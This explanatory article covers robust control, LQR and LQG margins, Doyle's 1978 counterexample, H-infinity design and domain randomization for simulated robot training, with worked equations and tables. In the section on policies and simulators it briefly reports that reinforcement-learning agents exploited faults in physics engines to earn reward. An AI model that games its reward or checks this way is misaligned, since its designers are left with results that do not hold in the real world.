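# Robust control theory and domain randomization

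## Controllers, models and simulators

Robust control is the branch of control engineering that designs one controller for a set of possible machines and proves that it keeps every one of them stable. Domain randomization is a way of training robots in which a learning algorithm tunes a controller in computer simulations whose physical constants, such as masses and friction coefficients, vary randomly between runs. Control engineers worked out most of robust control in the 1980s, and roboticists took up domain randomization widely after 2017. Engineers design a controller using a mathematical description that never quite matches the real machine, and both methods are meant to make the controller work despite the mismatch.

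### The feedback loop

Control engineers call the physical system under control, such as an aircraft, a motor or a robot arm, the plant. According to *Feedback Control Theory* (Doyle, Francis and Tannenbaum, 1990), most controllers compare the signal of interest with its desired value and use the discrepancy to compute a correction. The correction changes the plant, and sensors measure the change and send the measurement back to the controller, which closes the loop. An early example in *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) is the governor of a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, a pair of spinning balls swings outward and closes the throttle, which slows the engine down. Feedback makes a machine less sensitive to changes in load and to variation in its own parts, but it can also produce oscillations or a runaway that the machine would never show without it.

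A single equation is enough to show both effects. Let x(t) be the tilt of a balancing robot at time step t, measured from upright:

x(t+1) = a x(t) + u(t)

Here x is the state, the information about the present that, together with future inputs, determines what the plant does next. The input u is the push from the motors, and a is a constant of the plant. With a = 1.5 and no input, the tilt grows by half at every step and the robot falls over. Suppose the controller is u(t) = k x(t), where the designer chooses the number k, called the gain. Then x(t+1) = (a + k) x(t), so after t steps the tilt is (a + k)^t times its initial value. The tilt dies away exactly when |a + k| is below 1. The system is then stable, meaning that the robot comes back upright after a push. With k = −1.1, a + k is 0.4, so each step removes 60% of the tilt.

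Real plants need several state variables, so matrices A, B and K replace the plain numbers. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie (2026), in *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems*, write the stability condition as ρ(A + BK) < 1, where ρ is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. For a single state variable, this condition reduces to |a + k| < 1.

Suppose, though, that the nominal model, the designer's best single description of the plant, has a = 1.5, but the real robot carries an unexpected load and has a = 2.2. The same gain now gives a + k = 1.1, so the tilt grows by 10% a step until the robot falls. No calculation on the nominal model would have revealed this, because the controller works very well on that model. This problem is small enough to identify every plant that k = −1.1 stabilizes, which are those with a between 0.1 and 2.1. A different gain would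 shift this interval, but its width is always 2. If the designer knows only that a lies between 0 and 3, no fixed k can stabilize every possible plant.

### Parameter error, unmodelled dynamics and noise

A wrong value of a is a parameter error, meaning that the equation has the right form but a wrong number. Models also leave out effects such as motor lag, delays from sensors and computers, and the bending of parts that the equations treat as rigid. Engineers call these effects unmodelled dynamics. Noise, such as wind or sensor error, acts on the loop from outside. Doyle and colleagues represent all of these in one formula, y = (P + Δ)u + n, where y is the output, P the nominal model, Δ the unknown departure of the plant from it, and n the noise or disturbance. Their running example is the Keck telescope in Hawaii, whose 10-metre mirror consists of 36 segments that a control system has to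 keep aligned. The equations assume rigid segments and use measured masses and dimensions. Wind gusts, temperature changes and the shifting direction of gravity also disturb the mirror.

The distinction matters because these errors do different kinds of damage. Take the robot with a + k = 0.4 and add a disturbance of size at most W at each step. The tilt no longer dies out, but it ends up within W/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 W. In a linear loop, noise of this kind shakes the plant about and cannot make a stable loop unstable. A delay can. Leave a at exactly 1.5, so that the nominal model has the right number in it, and let the measurement reach the controller one step late:

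x(t+1) = 1.5 x(t) − 1.1 x(t−1)

The robot now rocks back and forth, and the swings grow by about 5% a step. Choosing the gain for safety against errors in a does not help. The safest gain against those errors is k = −1.5, which puts 1.5 in the middle of the interval of plants it stabilizes, but with the delay its swings grow by 22% a step. To keep the robot stable with the delay, the designer needs a gentler gain, between −1 and −0.5.

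A claim that a controller is robust means little until one adds what it is robust against. Doyle and colleagues define robustness in terms of a controller, a set of plants, and a property that should hold for every plant in the set. If the property is stability, they call it robust stability. The set is the uncertainty set, and the designer has to assume that it contains the true plant. It may be an interval for one parameter, such as the imprecisely known damping of a mass on a spring. Doyle and colleagues hold that every model used for feedback design should also allow for unmodelled dynamics, above all at high frequency, whereas other kinds of uncertainty arise only in some problems.

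### Frequency response and stability margins

When a steady sine wave is fed into a stable linear system, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, which may differ in size and be shifted in time. The ratio of output size to input size is the gain at that frequency, and the shift, measured in degrees with 360 to a cycle, is the phase. The frequency response is the gain and phase at every frequency. A pure delay leaves the size unchanged but adds a phase lag proportional to frequency. A delay of a tenth of a second is 36 degrees of a wave that repeats once a second, but 180 degrees, or half a cycle, of one that repeats five times a second, so a delay too short to matter in slow movements can ruin fast ones. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, the nominal model is commonly quite accurate at low frequencies and less accurate at high ones, where small stray effects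 and nonlinearities become significant and engineers may not have found it worth the effort to measure them.

Engineers can test a feedback loop's stability by cutting it at one point, injecting a sine wave there, and measuring what returns after passing through the controller and plant. If the wave returns at the same size and in step with the original, it will sustain itself when the loop is closed, and the machine will oscillate. Corrective feedback carries a minus sign, which is equivalent to half a cycle of lag, so the wave returns in step at the frequency where the controller and plant together add another 180 degrees. The loop is usually stable if the wave at that frequency returns smaller than it went in, but there are exceptions. Åström and Murray give an example of a stable loop in which the wave returns in step and twelve times larger. The exact test, which Harry Nyquist published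 in 1932, uses the gain and phase across all frequencies.

The gain margin is the factor by which a loop's gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable, and the phase margin is the extra phase lag it can tolerate, each with nothing else changed. Åström and Murray analyze the loop 3/(s+1)³, which has three identical lags in series and amplifies slow signals threefold. Its gain margin is 2.67 and its phase margin is 41.7 degrees, equivalent to about 0.7 seconds of additional delay if time is measured in seconds. They consider gain margins of 2 to 5 and phase margins of 30 to 60 degrees reasonable. Some loops also have a lower limit on gain. With k = −1.1, the balancing robot falls if the effective gain rises above 2.27 times its design value, or if it drops below 0.45 times that value, because the motors then push too weakly to hold the robot up.

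Large gain and phase margins don't guarantee good behavior. Another loop in Åström and Murray has a gain margin of 266 and a phase margin of 70 degrees, yet it oscillates heavily after a simple change of command. Each margin measures how much one quantity can change while the other stays fixed, but small changes in both at once can destabilize a loop that would tolerate a large change in either. The disk margin, a later measure, covers simultaneous changes. A more basic limitation is that gain and phase margins are calculated for the nominal plant. Whether a factor of 2.67 is enough depends on how much the real plant might differ from the nominal one, which the curve doesn't show.

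### Policies and simulators

Robot learning uses different names for much the same objects. In reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve behaviour by trial and error, the controller is called a policy. It maps observations to actions and is usually a neural network with many adjustable weights. The designer defines a reward, a number computed at each step, which might be high when the robot is upright and low when it wastes energy. The learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the return, which is the expected sum of rewards over an episode, often with later rewards counting for less. If the reward is the negative of a control engineer's cost, raising the return is the same as lowering the cost.

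Trial and error takes an enormous number of trials, which are slow and expensive on a physical robot. Researchers therefore run most of them in a simulator, a program that computes the motion of bodies step by step from the laws of mechanics. In control terms, a simulator with fixed parameters is a nominal model, even if it has thousands of lines of code instead of one equation. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues attribute the "reality gap", the mismatch between simulator and hardware, to physical effects that the simulator omits, inaccurate parameter estimates, and the approximations of numerical integration. Control engineers call the first two unmodelled dynamics and parameter errors.

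Learning adds a further danger because the algorithm searches for whatever earns reward, including quirks of the simulator that do not exist in the real world. Muratore and colleagues cite agents that gained an advantage by exploiting faults in the physics engine. Friction is also hard to model, and simulators often have too little of it, so a policy may send motor commands too weak to move the real robot. An error in a parameter can make the real robot's motion unstable and endanger people nearby. Muratore and colleagues report a consensus that more accurate simulators alone will not close the gap between simulation and reality.

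### Worst cost or average cost

If the designer cannot know the plant exactly, one controller has to serve many possible plants, and there are two standard ways to choose it. Write C(K, θ) for the cost that controller K runs up on the plant with parameters θ. Robust control takes an uncertainty set G and minimizes the worst cost in it:

minimize over K: the largest C(K, θ) for θ in G

Domain randomization takes a probability distribution D over the parameters, the randomization distribution, and minimizes the average:

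minimize over K: the expected value of C(K, θ) for θ drawn from D

Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, compare robust control and domain randomization for a linear system with unknown parameters. Their worst-case formula is slightly unusual because it measures how far each plant's cost exceeds the lowest cost any controller could achieve on that plant. They also include certainty equivalence, which designs the controller as if the estimated model were exactly right.

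The balancing robot is simple enough to solve for all three. It starts at x = 1, and each step adds x² + u² to the total cost. If the loop is stable, the total is (1 + k²)/(1 − (a + k)²); otherwise it is infinite. In this example, the estimate is a = 1.5, but the true value may be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.8. The average treats all values in that range as equally likely.

| Design | Gain k | Cost if a = 1.5 | Average cost | Worst cost | Stable for a between |
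|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −1.087 | 2.63 | 2.84 | 4.44 | 0.09 and 2.09 |
| Lowest average cost | −1.154 | 2.65 | 2.81 | 4.00 | 0.15 and 2.15 |
| Lowest worst cost | −1.402 | 2.99 | 3.09 | 3.52 | 0.40 and 2.40 |

The worst-case gain is the best gain for a = 1.8, the hardest plant in the set. Its cost is about 10% higher than the averaging design's on average, but 12% lower on the hardest plant. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often such plants occur, which the worst-case formula ignores. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie state the usual complaints that worst-case design can be conservative, giving up performance to guard against plants that may never occur, and that domain randomization generally comes without a guarantee.

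The worst-case calculation proves that for every a from 1.2 to 1.8, the loop is stable and the cost is at most 3.52. The proof holds as long as the plant obeys the equation and a lies in that interval, so it no longer applies if a delay is added. Domain randomization usually produces a score rather than a proof. The designer can't compute the average cost exactly for a complicated simulator, so they draw M plants at random, average the cost over them, and report how the policy performed on those plants or on a new batch.

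For the robot with one state variable, the difference is hardly noticeable, because a gain that stabilizes two values of a also stabilizes every value between them. With two state variables, this is no longer true. For example, in one closed loop the first variable might become four times the second at each step while the second becomes zero, and in another loop the roles might be exchanged. In either loop, any deviation disappears after two steps. In the loop halfway between them, each variable becomes twice the other, so the deviation doubles at every step. A batch of samples can include both stable loops and miss the unstable one between them.

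Averages can also hide failures when training episodes are finite. In the linear problem of Fujinami and colleagues, the cost accumulates over unlimited time, so the average is infinite if the controller fails to stabilize even a small fraction of the distribution, and the optimizer has to avoid such controllers. Simulated training usually runs in finite episodes. A tilt that grows by 10% a step is less than seven times its initial size after 20 steps, and good results on other plants can outweigh it. Finite episodes can also hide the fact that the range of plants is too wide. For a between 0 and 3, no fixed gain is stable throughout, and an exact worst-case design will show this. Doyle and colleagues say that any theory of feedback should "indicate directly and unambiguously when the performance objectives cannot be met". Training on finite episodes would still return a gain with a finite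 average score, and the designer would have to search for the plants on which the robot falls.

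## Optimal control and its missing margins, 1960 to 1978

The certainty-equivalence design for the balancing robot, with its gain of −1.087, is a small case of the linear quadratic regulator (LQR). The LQR comes from optimal control, in which the designer expresses the goals as a cost function and computes the controller that minimizes it. Researchers developed the linear version from about 1960. In *Optimal Linear Control*, the final report of a Honeywell research program for the US Navy, Harvey, Safonov and colleagues (1979) list the promised benefits of linear optimal control: the best possible performance, guaranteed stability, coordinated use of all of a machine's inputs, and design by computer. They add that, with few exceptions, these benefits had not materialized, and that working engineers still used the older frequency-response methods.

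### Quadratic cost, state feedback and the Kalman filter

Most of this theory treats time as continuous. The plant is dx/dt = Ax + Bu, and the cost is

J = ∫ (xᵀQx + uᵀRu) dt

where the matrix Q sets the price of deviations and R the price of effort. If sensors measure every state variable, the best controller is u = −Kx, with a fixed matrix of gains K. A computer finds K by solving an algebraic Riccati equation, which is a quadratic equation whose unknown is a matrix. Choosing Q and R was harder. Harvey and colleagues complain that nobody had a clear rule for it, and that the procedure had no connection to the gain and phase margins in engineers' specifications.

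Sensors rarely measure the whole state. The linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) problem therefore adds random noise to the plant and to the measurement y = Cx. The controller now needs an estimate x̂ of the state, which it gets from a Kalman filter, a copy of the model that runs alongside the plant and corrects itself with each measurement:

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂)

The filter gain L depends on the relative strength of the two noises. If the sensor noise is weak and the plant disturbances are strong, L is large and the estimate follows the measurement closely.

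According to the separation principle, the designer can solve the two problems independently. K comes from the LQR problem, as if the state were known, and L comes from the noise. Connecting them through u = −Kx̂ gives the controller with the lowest expected cost. This works because the plant and the filter both contain the term Bu, which cancels in the estimation error e = x − x̂. The error therefore obeys de/dt = (A − LC)e plus noise, whatever the controller does. The term cancels only if the filter's B equals the real plant's B.

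### The margins of LQR

Engineers had a respectable reason to expect robustness from an optimum. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman, after whom the filter is named, showed that every LQR loop with one input satisfies a simple inequality. Cut the loop at the plant's input and write its gain and phase at frequency ω as one complex number ℓ(ω), whose length is the gain and whose angle is the phase. A wave that sustains itself corresponds to ℓ(ω) = −1, the edge of instability. Kalman's inequality is

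|1 + ℓ(ω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency

so ℓ never comes closer to −1 than a distance of 1. Both margins follow from this. Where ℓ has length 1, it lies on the unit circle at least one unit away from −1, and a chord of length 1 spans 60 degrees of that circle, so the phase can shift by up to 60 degrees. Multiplying the gain by a factor m can bring ℓ to −1 only if ℓ is a negative real number, and the inequality leaves only the numbers from −2 downward. The loop therefore survives any increase in gain, and any decrease that leaves more than half of it.

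Safonov and Athans (1977), in *Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators*, extended the result to plants with several inputs, where the gains or phases of all the inputs may change at once. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, credit the gain part of the result to a 1975 master's thesis by P. K. Wong at MIT. The guarantee holds for every plant and every choice of weights, which no classical method could offer.

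The LQR guarantee has limits even when sensors measure everything. Harvey and colleagues point out that an LQR loop attenuates fast signals only in inverse proportion to frequency, which may not be enough where the model is poor. The tolerance for unlimited gain also holds only in continuous time. The balancing robot acts in steps, so its gain has an upper limit of about 2.3 times the design value. If the tilt grew tenfold per step instead of by 50%, the LQR gain for the same cost would be −9.90, and the robot would tolerate a gain error of only about 10% in either direction.

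### Doyle's counterexample

John Doyle, then a consultant at Honeywell, asked whether any guarantee survives once a Kalman filter is in the loop. The abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, reads in full: "There are none." The proof is a single example with two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + mu + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w and v are white noises with intensities σ and 1. The designer believes that the input gain m is exactly 1. The controller is designed to minimize the integral of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², so a large q penalizes deviations heavily relative to control effort. Without control, any deviation grows exponentially.

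For this plant the Riccati equation shrinks to f² = 4f + q, and the optimal controller is u = −f(x₁ + x₂) with

f = 2 + √(4 + q)

The filter problem is its mirror image. Both filter gains equal d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

Suppose first that sensors measure both states. The closed loop then has the characteristic polynomial s² + (mf − 2)s + 1. In continuous time, the loop is stable exactly when all the roots of this polynomial, which are the loop's eigenvalues, have negative real parts. That requires m > 2/f. Since f is always above 4, the loop remains stable if the gain is halved or increased by any amount, as Kalman's inequality implies.

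With only y available, the controller has to use the estimates:

dx̂₁/dt = x̂₁ + x̂₂ + d(y − x̂₁)

dx̂₂/dt = x̂₂ + u + d(y − x̂₁)

u = −f(x̂₁ + x̂₂)

The filter contains u where the plant contains mu. Combining the four equations gives the characteristic polynomial

s⁴ + (d + f − 4)s³ + (df − 2d − 2f + 6)s² + [d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df]s + [1 + (1 − m)df]

Only the last two coefficients depend on m. If the constant term is negative, the polynomial is negative at s = 0 and positive for large s, so it crosses zero at some positive s, and the plant has a motion that grows exponentially. The constant term turns negative when

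m > 1 + 1/(df)

so the loop is unstable for any m above that value. The coefficient of s sets a limit on the other side, because a stable polynomial needs it to be positive too, and that fails once m drops to 1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df).

With q = σ = 1, both gains are 4.24 and the upper limit is 1.056. With q = σ = 1000, both gains are 33.7 and the limit is 1.0009, so a motor a tenth of a percent stronger than its data sheet specifies destabilizes the plant. The complete stability test gives lower limits of 0.92 and 0.973 for the two cases. Raising q and σ further brings both limits arbitrarily close to 1, which proves the abstract's claim. Lowering them doesn't fix the design, because the gains d and f are always above 4, so no choice of q and σ lets the loop tolerate a 6.25% increase in gain.

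### Why a sharper optimum is more fragile

If m is not 1, the cancellation behind the separation principle fails, and the term (m − 1)Bu drives the estimation error. This error enters the estimate through d, the estimate sets the input through f, and the input drives the error again. This is why the modelling error appears in the polynomial multiplied by df.

With q = σ = 1, no noise, and m at its limit of 1.056, the plant can rest at x₁ = 1.056 and x₂ = −1.056, well away from its target, with x̂₁ = 1 and a constant input u = 1. Measurement and estimate differ by 0.056, and this difference, multiplied by d, is just enough to hold the filter still as well, so nothing in the loop moves the plant back. With larger d and f, a smaller difference between measurement and estimate can hold the loop in such a position, so a smaller error in m is enough to cause this.

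On the nominal plant, a large q gives tighter control and a large σ gives a faster filter. The cost J accounts for deviations, effort and the two noises but not for an error in m, so minimizing it does nothing to preserve a margin against that error. Doyle remarked that designers of the time often increased q and σ to make a loop less sensitive to errors, but in his example increasing them makes the margins worse. He also wrote that stable plants can have vanishing margins, though his note gives no example. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) repeats that claim and uses a discrete-time version of Doyle's plant to test reinforcement learning.

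### Loop transfer recovery

The 1978 note ended by suggesting, as a repair, that the filter be designed for noise that isn't there. Doyle and Stein (1979), in *Robustness with observers*, turned this into a procedure that became known as loop transfer recovery. (*A generalization of the Linear Quadratic Gaussian Loop Transfer Recovery procedure (LQG/LTR)* credits Huibert Kwakernaak with proposing the idea first.) The designer adds fictitious noise that enters the plant where the control input does. As the intensity of this noise increases, the margins of the LQG loop approach those of the LQR loop. But Harvey and colleagues point out that the filter then estimates the state less accurately under the noise that actually occurs.

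The effect of increasing σ depends on where the noise enters. In Doyle's example, w acts equally on both equations, and its two effects on x₁ cancel if w is constant. Increasing σ then reduces the margins. If the noise enters only the second equation, alongside u, the same increase restores them. The table gives margins for the plant with q = 1 throughout.

| Controller | Stable for m between | Extra phase lag tolerated | Extra delay tolerated (time units) |
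|---|---|---|---|
| LQR, both states measured | 0.47 and infinity | 62° | 0.27 |
| LQG, Doyle's noise, σ = 1 | 0.92 and 1.06 | 9° | 0.13 |
| LQG, noise at the input, intensity 1 | 0.91 and 1.08 | 9° | 0.13 |
| LQG, noise at the input, intensity 10⁶ | 0.52 and 6.05 | 51° | 0.25 |
| LQG, noise at the input, intensity 10¹² | 0.47 and 168 | 61° | 0.27 |
| PID | 0.33 and infinity | 46° | 0.08 |

The last row is a PID controller, a common industrial type that sums terms proportional to the error, its integral and its rate of change. Its settings come from a textbook tuning rule that treats the plant as a pure double integrator (1/s²). Like the LQG controllers, it measures only y. Its gain and phase margins are ordinary, so the tiny margins come from the LQG design and not from an impossibly hard plant. However, the PID controller tolerates less delay than Doyle's LQG controller because it reacts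 much faster.

Loop transfer recovery is complete only for plants that do not first move the wrong way when pushed. Ursu and Toader argue that an LQG design can lose its robustness even with this recovery.

### How the field took it

By 1978 optimal control had a reputation for disappointing in practice. Safonov and Fan recount a classified study for the Trident submarine in which an LQG controller made the simulated vessel surface unexpectedly in moderately rough seas. A study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft recommended modifying the theoretical design with "common sense pragmatic techniques". Rosenbrock and McMorran had objected in 1971 that LQG theory ignored the need for a loop to tolerate changes of gain. Safonov and Fan place the turn from optimality to robustness at MIT in 1975 and describe its acceptance as almost immediate. On their account, Doyle's 1978 counterexample was one milestone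 in a change already under way.

Doyle later dismissed the LQR guarantees as well as the hopes for LQG. In *Robust and optimal control* (Doyle, 1996) he wrote that the guarantees "were of no practical value" and that the notion of guaranteed margins is "a bit silly". His slides for a 2014 conference, *40 years of robust control*, explain that the possible margins depend on the plant, so no design method can guarantee them for all plants. He still singled out LQG for criticism because it "can be gratuitously fragile". The machine-learning researcher Ben Recht makes a similar argument in his 2026 lecture notes, *At least it's an ethos?*, which call the LQR margins "a bit of a mathematical illusion" once measurement noise is included.

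"No practical value" is too strong for plants whose sensors measure the state. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026), a study of an unwanted rolling oscillation in aircraft, finds equally large margins for an LQR and a rival design on the plant it examines. The advantage it claims for the LQR is that Kalman's inequality applies at every flight condition in a production design.

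Doyle's warning still applies when measurements are noisy and partial. In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (2026), Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues prove a lower bound on the excess cost of any algorithm that computes a controller from recorded data, and show that variants of Doyle's example can also require a lot of data. The problem appeared in the control of mirror alignment at LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory. In *Robust Bilinear-Noise-Optimal Control for Gravitational-Wave Detectors* (2026), every LQG controller that beat the hand-tuned one on both performance measures had a poor phase margin. The remedy was to add a limit on the loop's H-infinity norm, the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal's energy. Control engineers made this norm the basis of a new design method in the 1980s.

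## Uncertainty sets and H-infinity control, 1966 to 1989

The H-infinity norm of a stable linear system with one input and one output is its peak gain over all frequencies. If the norm of G, written ‖G‖∞, is 2, the output can never be more than twice the size of the input. A signal's size here is the square root of its energy, which is the integral of its square. In a system with several inputs and outputs, the gain at each frequency also depends on the mix of inputs, and the norm is the largest gain over all frequencies and mixes. The norm is useful for robustness because of a theorem that George Zames published about fifteen years before he proposed using the norm to design controllers.

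### The small-gain theorem

Zames (1966), in *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one*, looked for conditions on the parts of a feedback loop that keep all its signals bounded, even if the parts are nonlinear or vary with time. A system's gain is the largest ratio of its output size to its input size. By the small-gain theorem, a loop in which two stable systems with gains g₁ and g₂ feed each other is stable if g₁g₂ < 1.

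The proof takes two inequalities. Call the inputs of the two systems e₁ and e₂, and let outside disturbances d₁ and d₂ enter at the same points. Each input is a disturbance plus the other system's output, so

|e₁| ≤ |d₁| + g₂|e₂| and |e₂| ≤ |d₂| + g₁|e₁|

where the bars denote size. Substituting the second into the first gives

|e₁| ≤ (|d₁| + g₂|d₂|) / (1 − g₁g₂)

which is finite when the product of the gains is below 1. Each trip around the loop shrinks a signal by at least the factor g₁g₂, and the echoes add up to a convergent geometric series. (A careful proof first runs the argument over a finite stretch of time, because it can't assume at the outset that e₁ has finite size.)

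The theorem ignores phase, so it is often far too conservative. The loop 3/(s+1)³ from the first section is stable, but it fails the condition because its gain is 3 at low frequencies. Any loop that suppresses slow disturbances needs a gain well above 1 at low frequencies, so designers cannot get useful feedback by keeping the gain of the whole loop below 1. Robust control instead applies the theorem to a different loop, with the unknown part of the plant on one side and everything known on the other.

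### Multiplicative uncertainty

An expression such as 3/(s+1)³ is a transfer function. Setting s = jω, where j is the square root of −1 and ω the frequency in radians per second, gives the frequency response as a complex number. The most common uncertainty set in H-infinity control consists of all plants of the form

G = G₀(1 + WΔ), with ‖Δ‖∞ < 1

G₀ is the nominal model and Δ is any stable linear system whose norm is below 1. The weight W is a fixed transfer function that limits the relative error at each frequency. Where |W| is 0.1, the true response lies in a disk centered on the nominal response, with a radius 10% of the nominal response's magnitude. The gain may be wrong by 10%, or the phase by about 6 degrees, or both by somewhat less. Where |W| reaches 1, the designer knows nothing about the phase. Doyle and colleagues also require every plant in the set to have the same unstable poles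 as G₀. A pole is a value of s at which the transfer function becomes infinite, and a pole with a positive real part corresponds to a motion that grows exponentially.

An engineer can find W by repeating a frequency-response experiment many times, fitting a nominal model, and making |W| large enough to cover every run's relative deviation from that model. In *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (2020), Seiler, Packard and Gahinet plot such data for many Seagate hard disk drives. A simple model matches all the drives up to 2 or 3 radians per second on a normalized scale, but above that both gain and phase vary from drive to drive. The weight therefore usually rises with frequency.

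Intervals for the constant a and any other parameters describe only plants that obey the same equation with different numbers in it. Δ has no fixed equation, so the set can also include unmodelled dynamics that the designer can't list. Δ may contain one neglected lag, fifty bending modes, or a pure delay, which no finite number of state variables reproduces exactly.

To test a controller K against the whole set, write L = G₀K for the nominal loop and

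T = L/(1 + L)

for the response of its output to commands. Let u be the controller's output and v the output of Δ, so that v = Δu. The plant's output is G₀(u + Wv), and the controller turns it into

u = −L(u + Wv), which gives u = −WTv

So Δ turns u into v, and the rest of the loop turns v back into u with gain |WT|. If the nominal loop is stable, the small-gain theorem guarantees stability for every plant in the set when

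|W(jω)T(jω)| < 1 at every frequency

The same test follows from Nyquist's criterion and the identity 1 + (1 + WΔ)L = (1 + L)(1 + WΔT). When the test holds, the factor 1 + WΔT stays inside a disk around 1 that excludes 0, so it can't change how many times the loop's Nyquist curve encircles the critical point.

Here the small-gain theorem is no longer conservative. If |WT| exceeds 1 at some frequency, some Δ of norm below 1 has the phase needed to bring a wave of that frequency back in step and destabilize the loop. *The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* proves a counterpart for nonlinear or time-varying perturbations, using a modified form of the theorem. Any conservatism comes from the uncertainty set, which may contain plants that never occur.

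The test also limits how fast a loop can respond. |T| has to stay below 1 at frequencies where the relative error may exceed 100%, so the designer has to reduce the loop gain before reaching the high frequencies where the model is unreliable.

### An integrator with an unknown delay

In one example, the plant is the integrator 1/s, whose output changes at a rate equal to its input, like the water level in a tank. The controller is a gain k, and the loop contains an unknown delay of up to τ seconds. The nominal model has no delay, so T = k/(s + k).

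A delay of θ seconds multiplies the frequency response by e^(−jωθ). The relative error is |e^(−jωθ) − 1|, which is never more than ωθ, so the weight W = τs covers every delay in the range. Then

|WT| = kτω/√(ω² + k²)

which rises toward kτ as the frequency increases but never reaches it. The test guarantees stability for k up to 1/τ.

The gain k/ω equals 1 at ω = k, where the integrator contributes 90 degrees of lag and the delay contributes kτ radians. The exact stability limit for this loop is the gain at which these lags add up to 180 degrees, k = π/(2τ). With τ = 0.1 seconds, the true limit is 15.7 and the test allows gains only up to 10, so it excludes a little over a third of the stable range.

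Most of this loss comes from the weight τs. At high frequencies it allows for relative errors of 1,000% or more, although a delay can never cause an error above 200%. Doyle and colleagues use a different weight for the same range of delays, but theirs is too large at low frequencies. The table gives the guaranteed gain for these two weights and for two that fit the delay error more closely.

| Weight for delays up to 0.1 s | Guaranteed stable for k up to |
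|---|---|
| 0.21s/(0.1s + 1), from Doyle and colleagues | 9.1 |
| 0.1s | 10.0 |
| 0.1s/(0.028s + 1) | 13.9 |
| Smallest disk that covers the delays at each frequency | 14.8 |
| Exact limit, without disks | 15.7 |

Filling in the disk causes a loss of about 6% here, and a convenient choice of weight can cause several times that. The loss matters less in practice than it appears to in the table. At k = 10 and the full delay, the phase margin is 33 degrees, already near the bottom of the range that Åström and Murray consider reasonable, and few engineers would therefore want a gain of 15.

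An uncertainty disk sometimes adds no conservatism. Doyle and colleagues cover the plant c/(s − 2), where c lies between 0.1 and 10, with a nominal c of 5.05 and a constant weight of 0.98. For a constant-gain controller, the small-gain test and the exact stability condition both require a gain above 20.

### The disk margin

When the engineer has no weight, the same reasoning still gives a single number for a loop's robustness. Multiply the loop by an unknown complex factor f, so that its length changes the gain and its angle the phase. The symmetric disk margin uses the factors

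f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), with |δ| < α

which form a disk containing f = 1. The disk margin is the largest α for which the loop remains stable whatever f in this disk multiplies it. Seiler and colleagues give the formula

α = 1/‖S − ½‖∞, where S = 1/(1 + L)

S is the sensitivity, the factor by which feedback changes the effect of a disturbance on the output. In terms of ordinary margins, α corresponds to a gain range from (2 − α)/(2 + α) to its reciprocal when only the gain varies, and to a phase range of ±2 arctan(α/2) when only the phase varies.

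Their example is the loop 25/(s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10). Before it becomes unstable, the gain alone can rise by a factor of 3.6, or the phase alone can lag by 29.1 degrees. The peak of |S − ½| is 2.18, so α = 0.46. This guarantees stability for gain factors between 0.63 and 1.59, for phase changes up to 25.8 degrees, and for every combination inside the disk. The smallest destabilizing factor, measured by |δ|, is 1.128 − 0.483j. It adds 23 degrees of lag and raises the gain by 23%, far less than the gain margin of 3.6 allows when the gain changes alone.

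Seiler and colleagues generalize the formula with a skew parameter that shifts the disk toward gain increases or decreases. At one setting, the disk margin is 1/‖S‖∞, the shortest distance between the loop's frequency response and −1. Kalman's inequality implies that this margin is at least 1 for every single-input LQR loop. For Doyle's LQG counterexample with q = σ = 1, the 5.6% limit on the gain alone means the symmetric disk margin is at most 0.054.

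They also warn that a computer searching over a rich class of controllers can improve both the gain and phase margins while making the loop more fragile to simultaneous changes in gain and phase. Hand-designed controllers seldom had enough adjustable parameters for this to happen. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) report in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* that US Federal Aviation Administration regulations refer to gain and phase margins. They train neural networks to meet a disk margin instead.

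### Zames's design problem

The small-gain test checks a finished controller. Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, made choosing the controller an optimization problem in the H-infinity norm. LQG design assumes noise with one known spectrum, but an engineer may know only that the disturbance belongs to some set. Zames's example was audio equipment, where the signal may occupy a narrow band anywhere between 20 and 20,000 hertz.

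Zames had a second objection to the quadratic norm behind LQG. Two systems can both be small in that norm while their cascade is large, which makes it hard to track the effect of an uncertain component through a loop. The H-infinity norm satisfies ‖PQ‖∞ ≤ ‖P‖∞‖Q‖∞, as the small-gain argument requires. Zames acknowledged that minimizing this norm means designing for the worst case. He wanted a measure that works for interconnected systems, and he didn't claim that worst cases describe uncertainty more faithfully than averages.

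His problem was to find the stabilizing controller with the smallest ‖W₁S‖∞, where the designer chooses the weight W₁. The weight is necessary because no physical loop responds to infinitely fast signals, so S tends to 1 at high frequencies and ‖S‖∞ cannot fall below 1. With a weight that is large at low frequencies, the designer can prioritize suppressing slow disturbances and accept less suppression at other frequencies.

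Zames showed that feedback can make the weighted sensitivity as small as desired if the model is exact and the plant has no right half-plane zeros. A right half-plane zero is a value z with positive real part at which the plant's transfer function is zero. A plant with such a zero typically moves the wrong way at first when its input changes. The loop gain is zero at z for every stabilizing controller, so S(z) = 1 and ‖W₁S‖∞ can't fall below |W₁(z)|. Zames also showed that uncertainty about the plant reduces what feedback can achieve.

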